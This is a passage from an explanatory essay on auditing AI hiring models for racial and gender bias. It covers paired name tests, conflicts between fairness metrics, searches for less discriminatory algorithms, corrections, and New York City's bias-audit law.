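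The proposal's main examples are defamation and copyright, but it can also apply to hiring. A court could ask what a reasonable developer would have done to find and reduce the name gap, and what a reasonable employer would have done before relying on the model. A large developer that never ran a paired test would probably fail this standard.

A standard of reasonable care differs from disparate-impact law, which asks whether a practice with unequal effects is justified, however carefully the employer chose it. Under a reasonable-care standard, an applicant might have no remedy if a competent audit had missed the gap. Ayres and Balkin also allow for stricter standards, and a court that presumed intent from foreseeable effects would be much harder on employers. But that presumption conflicts with *Feeney* in constitutional cases and would greatly change disparate-treatment law, so it would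 be better for Congress to make the change than judges.

The Justice Department's approach would worsen the problem that worries Ayres and Balkin. If disparate-impact liability exists only to uncover hidden intent, there is little to uncover when an employer uses a biased model in good faith. An employer could then replace a prejudiced recruiter with a model that rejects the same applicants and be less likely to lose in court.

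## What should a fairness audit conclude from a disparity?

Courts separate the effects of a hiring practice from its justification and from the employer's intent. Auditors should do the same, because a difference between groups in a model's answers supports some conclusions without settling others. An auditor can reach as many as six findings about a disparity, each based on its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence |
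|---|---|
| **Outputs differ between groups** | Rates of favourable answers for each group, with the margin of error |
| **A sign of group membership causes the difference** | A paired test, with some unchanged CVs submitted twice to measure chance variation |
| **Someone is disadvantaged** | What the employer does with the answers, and to how many real applicants |
| **No adequate reason justifies it** | Whether the feature behind the gap predicts how well people do the job |
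| **A less discriminatory alternative exists** | Another practice that works about as well on new data with a smaller gap |
| **The people in charge knew** | Earlier audits, emails and the dates of decisions |

An auditor doesn't always need all of these. For example, when an employer sets a minimum height, no sign of an applicant's sex affects the decision, but the rule still excludes a larger share of women than men. The auditor can go straight to asking whether the rule is justified.

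The auditor can also ask whether the system has an attitude, such as a belief that Black applicants are less competent. None of the six findings depends on the answer, and answering the question requires much more evidence, including the model's behaviour across many tasks and usually its internal activity.

### The two CVs

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the model advanced 400 CVs under white names and 340 under Black names. This difference is larger than chance can explain, and because only the name changed, the name caused it. Calling it an effect of race requires a further step, since names also suggest class and age, and Hu doubts that changing a name amounts to changing someone's race.

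The result applies only to the set-up the auditor tested. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes tests in which models compared equally qualified candidates. Women did better than men whether or not a model could decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, however, white applicants did better than Black applicants only when models could decline. Gao and colleagues' audit showed that a new version of a model can also behave differently.

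A disparity in a paired test harms no one directly, because the applicants are invented. The same disparity would disadvantage real applicants if the employer interviewed only the people the model advances, but perhaps not if a recruiter read every CV before seeing the model's answer. People's responses to a system can also create a disparity. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites research on Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges elsewhere.

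The employer can't justify the name gap by qualifications, because they are the same in both versions. It could argue that names predict performance, but it would need evidence. Even an accurate generalisation about a group may be no defence in law. The employer in *Manhart* lost after charging women more for their pensions.

Qualifications matter more when an auditor compares real applicants, who differ in many ways. The auditor can estimate how much weight a model gives to each feature. Wang, Shen and Thaler did this for 29 models, using invented candidates whose qualifications they expressed as numbers. They could then separate the effect of a candidate's race, gender or disability from that of experience and skills.

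Dated documents can show whether the people in charge knew about a disparity at a given time. An employer that received the audit in March knew about the gap in April, but the audit doesn't show that it knew in January. An auditor who suspects that the employer should have known earlier can report that as a separate finding.

From the paired test alone, an auditor could report that this version of the model, with this prompt, advances CVs six percentage points less often when they carry these Black names, and that the name causes the gap. Calling the model racist would go well beyond the evidence, but reporting only a disparity would leave out the cause, which the auditor has established.

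### When equal answers are wrong

A paired test treats any difference between groups as a possible fault. That makes sense for two identical CVs, but some questions have different correct answers for different groups. For example, a shop that bans headgear may tell an applicant to take off a baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to reasonably accommodate a hijab.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight tests of whether language models recognise such differences, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer singles out one group in half of each test's questions and treats both groups alike in the other half. Four of the tests concern facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as whether a stereotype about one group does more harm than the same remark about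 another.

A model's "difference awareness" is *A*/1,000, where *A* is the number of questions on which it correctly singles out a group. Its "contextual awareness" is *A*/(*A* + *W*), where *W* is the number of questions on which it singles out a group when it should treat both alike. A model with 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones would score 0.6 and 0.75. Random guessing would score about a third on both measures, and a model that never distinguished between groups would score zero on difference awareness.

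Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had almost perfect scores of 0.95 or above on two older fairness tests, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. These models are now out of date, but the problem with the older tests remains. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests the researchers reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

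The researchers also tried four prompts that other teams had designed to reduce bias, such as an instruction not to consider protected traits. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. The asylum test was an exception, perhaps because the prompts made models less inclined to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to make more distinctions where they shouldn't.

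The four tests based on values are open to dispute. In one, the correct answer is that employers should make a greater effort to recruit certain under-represented groups, which opponents of affirmative action would reject. Wang, Phan and colleagues therefore advise people to choose the tests whose values they share, and not to average the results. The tests about facts are harder to dismiss, because a wrong answer about the law doesn't make a model fairer.

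In medicine, ignoring race can make a model less accurate for the group that already gets worse care. Suppose 20% of both Black and white patients have a family history of a cancer, but doctors have recorded it for 90% of the white patients who have one and only 50% of the Black patients who do. Among patients with no recorded family history, about 2% of white patients and 11% of Black patients actually have one. A model that ignores race will treat these patients alike and underestimate the risk to Black patients, who may then miss out on screening. A model that uses race can correct for the gap in the records. Wang, Phan and colleagues cite Zink and colleagues (2024), who found that medical models that ignore race can be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that use it.

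A paired test of the better medical model would find that its answer changes with the patient's race. The auditor would be right that race causes the difference but wrong to call it a fault, because the difference has an adequate reason and benefits patients. The name gap has no such reason. Someone could argue that a hiring model should use race in a similar way if employers' records understate what Black applicants can do. That argument would need good evidence about the records, and using race this way would be legally risky in the United States.

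### Why fairness measures conflict

Auditors often compare how accurate a system is for each group, as well as how often each group gets a favourable decision. The two sides in the dispute over COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, used different measures of accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. But among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely to have received a high-risk score, which the news organisation ProPublica considered unfair.

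A system usually can't satisfy both measures when the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs. The reason is a simple formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In hiring, the symbols have these meanings for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of applicants who would do the job well.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the applicants the model advances who would do the job well.
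- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants the model rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants the model advances.

The formula follows from counting people. The suitable people the model advances make up a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, it advances (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − *p*, the unsuitable share of the group, gives the false positive rate.

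Suppose the model has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for both groups, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Suitable applicants** | 500 | 300 |
| **Suitable and advanced** | 400 | 240 |
| **Unsuitable but advanced** | 100 | 60 |
| **False positive rate** | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
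| **Share advanced** | 50% | 30% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The employer could equalise these rates by advancing 80 more unsuitable applicants from group B. But then only 240 of the 380 people it advanced from that group would be suitable, so the PPV would fall from 80% to 63%. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

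Philosophers disagree about which measure matters. Brian Hedden thinks fairness requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, which supports the defenders of COMPAS. Hu objects that a score can mean the same thing for Black and white people but different things for other groups they belong to. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, because a difference may show that the decision-maker cares more about one group than the other. In the example, this ratio is one to one in both groups. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone object to models that are less accurate for disadvantaged groups when developers could reasonably improve them. The example model is correct for 80% of group A and 88% of group B, so their objection would not apply if B were the disadvantaged group.

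Yet the impact ratio is only 0.6, far below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could make this model look fair or unfair. It is better to choose the measure in advance and justify it by the consequences of each kind of mistake. In criminal justice, a false positive can put a harmless person in jail, while in hiring it gives an unsuitable candidate an interview. The auditor should also ask where the base rates come from. If "would do the job well" means "received good ratings from past managers", and those managers were prejudiced, the difference in base rates may partly reflect their prejudice.

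The conflict doesn't affect the name gap in the same way, because a paired test compares two applications that differ only in the name. A model can ignore names and still have unequal error rates, so an employer can't defend the name gap by citing the formula.

### Is there a less discriminatory alternative?

Even a useful model is hard to defend if another would work as well with a smaller disparity. Such alternatives may be common, because developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but make different decisions about individuals. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the law should therefore require developers and deployers to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model.

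It is easy to propose an alternative algorithm that only seems better. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe a rule that selects exactly the right people in the data a company used to build its model, then selects everyone who applies afterwards. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no employer could use it. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its likely performance on future applicants. A court could reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller disparity.

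Laufer and colleagues show that accuracy and equal selection rates are incompatible only for extremely accurate models, so a company whose model is less accurate can't cite that incompatibility to justify a disparity. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of suitable applicants it selects minus λ times the share of unsuitable ones, where λ is the relative weight given to bad choices. In the example with groups A and B, if λ is 1, the model's usefulness is 640/800 − 160/1,200, or about 0.67. A perfect model would select 500 people from A and 300 from B and score 1. Adding 200 unsuitable people from B would equalise the rates and reduce its score by 200/1,200, to about 0.83. Since the actual model scores only 0.67, some other set of choices would be equally useful and have no disparity.

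The calculation assumes perfect knowledge of who is suitable, so it doesn't show that anyone can build a model that makes those choices. But it does remove one excuse for not looking for a less discriminatory model. A company might also object that the search would take too much computing. Finding the least discriminatory model can be impractical, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about what the company knows, it can efficiently find one that is close to it.

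They also retrained a small prediction model up to 100 times on random samples of a standard dataset, then picked the version with the smallest disparity on separate data. As they tried more versions, the chosen version's disparity on a third set of data, which was not used to choose it, fell on average, and the model remained just as useful. But they also became less likely to have picked the version with the smallest disparity on that third set. An employer that tests twenty prompts and reports the smallest name gap faces the same problem, because part of its success will be luck. It should test the chosen prompt again with new CVs and names.

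Most employers could not afford to retrain a large language model a hundred times. They can more easily compare vendors, prompts or cut-off scores, or use a model only for jobs where it shows no clear gap between groups.

The evidence an auditor should use depends on the purpose of the finding. Suppose an employer chose between two models that looked equally good, and real applications later showed that the one it rejected had a smaller gap between groups. The later data are a good reason to switch, but they don't show that the employer chose badly, because it couldn't have known this at the time.

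### Should auditors investigate intent?

Auditors have a good case for ignoring intent. An applicant loses the same interview whether a model is prejudiced, imitates prejudiced writing or scores rare names lower. Auditors can measure that loss within days, but philosophers may never agree on whether a model has beliefs, so few auditors would report anything if they had to prove intent first.

Auditors have reason to investigate intent because it may predict what a system will do in situations nobody has tested. Suppose two models have the same six-point gap. One infers race and predicts that Black applicants will perform worse, while the other marks down any rare name. The first will probably also disadvantage graduates of Howard University, and perhaps suggest lower salaries for Black employees. The second will disadvantage white applicants with unusual names. An auditor who measured only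 the original gap would expect both models to behave alike.

The right fix also depends on the cause. Replacing names with numbers would fix the model that penalizes rare names, but the other model could still infer race from a college or a club. Wang, Shen and Thaler traced models' treatment of disabled candidates to the models' training. Their evidence was only suggestive, but it gave developers an idea of where to look for a remedy.

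However, most of these benefits come from knowing a disparity's cause and extent, and an auditor can find out both without deciding whether the model has an attitude. For the two models above, testing rare white names, common Black names and CVs without names would be enough. Calling the first model prejudiced would add a prediction only if the word implied something those tests had missed, such as that the model would find another way to exclude Black applicants after the developer blocked one.

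Human intent is different because people who want to discriminate can find other ways to do it. If a manager chose the model because it rejected Black applicants, correcting the model won't solve the problem, since the manager can change the prompt or ignore the results. So auditors should report the disparity without waiting for evidence of intent, investigate its cause whenever someone plans to fix it, and look into the motives of the people in charge if their explanations don't make sense.

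### Corrections and their side effects

A developer can retrain a model to treat the two names alike. Retraining changes the model for every customer, but it can overcorrect, which may be why several newer models favour Black names. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

An employer can easily remove names from CVs without access to the model, but other signs of race, such as the applicant's college, would remain. Removing the college too would discard information about education that the employer may have good reason to want.

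Editing a model's internal activity can neutralise several signs of race at once, and in hiring this caused little loss of accuracy. But a model that can't consider group membership might do worse on questions where membership is relevant, such as which applicants are entitled to a religious exception from a dress code. Using the edited model only for screening CVs would be safer.

Finally, an employer can change the cut-off. If the model takes two points off every CV with a Black name, and applicants need 70 to get an interview, the employer could accept 68 from those applicants. This would work only if the penalty were the same for all of them. It also requires treating applicants differently by apparent race, and Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race in employment-related tests since 1991.

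### Is correction itself discrimination?

Some critics think the other corrections discriminate too. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI act, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that the act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports the complaint's argument that liability based on statistics alone would force companies into "demographic-conscious engineering". PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* reports its further argument that, in hiring and student admissions, making a program more favourable to one group necessarily makes it less favourable to another.

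Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May, before it took effect, and companies have until January 2027 to comply with the new version, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The constitutional argument will remain relevant after the repeal because it resembles the Office of Legal Counsel's case against disparate-impact liability under Title VII.

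The argument about winners and losers applies to the name gap, but it doesn't show that correcting the gap is wrong. If the employer has a fixed number of interviews, some applicants with white names will lose theirs once the model stops responding to names. They lose an advantage they had only because of their names. The corrected model treats nobody worse because of race, although the developer had to think about race to correct it. The same correction would help white applicants if the model favoured Black names.

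The charge is stronger when the employer aims for equal selection rates whatever the cause of the gap. If two groups differ in relevant qualifications, equal rates may require the employer to favour some applicants because of their race. Some people think past injustice justifies this, but it is a different policy from removing the effect of a name, and an auditor who recommends it should say so. Narayanan recalls Barocas warning in 2017 that many attempts to make algorithms fair might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed.

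Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models falls in between. The chosen model may never use race, but the employer considered racial outcomes when choosing it. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to discarding test results, but said that employers may consider, before using a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Comparing models before anyone applies seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its results, although courts have not settled how *Ricci* applies to AI.

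### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require employers to audit hiring software for bias and publish the results. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools without a bias audit and notices to applicants (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year and report how often the tool selects people of each race and sex, or how often it scores them above the median, along with the impact ratios.

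The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require the auditor to find out why a gap exists, whether the tool predicts job performance, or whether a better tool is available. An audit can therefore fully comply with the law while establishing only that outputs differ between groups. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole decision process.

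Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a person's judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters give the model's answer less weight than their own reading of the CV, and outsiders can't easily check. When Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many were exempt.

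*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 published audits, 53% of which had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But the tools' actual disparities may be larger or smaller than reported, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Missing demographic data can change an impact ratio a lot. Suppose 100 applicants say they are Black and the tool advances 40 of them, while it advances 45% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.89. Another 50 applicants don't give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 40/150, and the ratio would fall to 0.59. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.33. Using this kind of extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they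 assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

Some audits contained almost no information about real hiring. An employer can rely on data from other companies that use the same tool, even if they set different cut-offs. It can also use "test data" when it has too few real applicants. In one case, the auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants.

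Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper reports that the state comptroller's office reviewed the city agency's work up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the recommended changes. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement under a new commissioner, who has more staff and money and has made algorithmic decisions a priority.

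### Can a fair model still be a bad one?

Narayanan doubts that better enforcement of such laws would achieve much. He thinks fairness metrics are at best signs that something may be wrong with a whole decision process, and that no one should treat them as targets. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. It would still have helped keep people in jail for crimes they hadn't committed, and many people object to that whatever the defendant's race.

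Hiring software can also be equally bad for everyone. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists tested a program that assessed applicants by video, and it gave the same video much higher scores after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A program that rejected people at random would have impact ratios close to 1, but its applicants would still have good reason to complain. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs in places like shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people. No comparison within a single tool would reveal this.

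Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage", because he thinks employers use hiring software to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose good staff. This is a strong objection to treating a good impact ratio as a seal of approval. It is less persuasive against a paired test that finds a name gap, because closing the gap would still help applicants with Black names while they waited for employers to improve the rest of the process. Narayanan also accepts that public pressure has fixed a few clearly discriminatory systems.

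Narayanan also argues that no metric can settle how much inequality a company has to correct. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency, but efficiency probably reflected a long history of segregation and unequal incomes. An auditor can measure that difference and perhaps find a delivery plan that reduces it, but Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how much Amazon should spend on reducing it.
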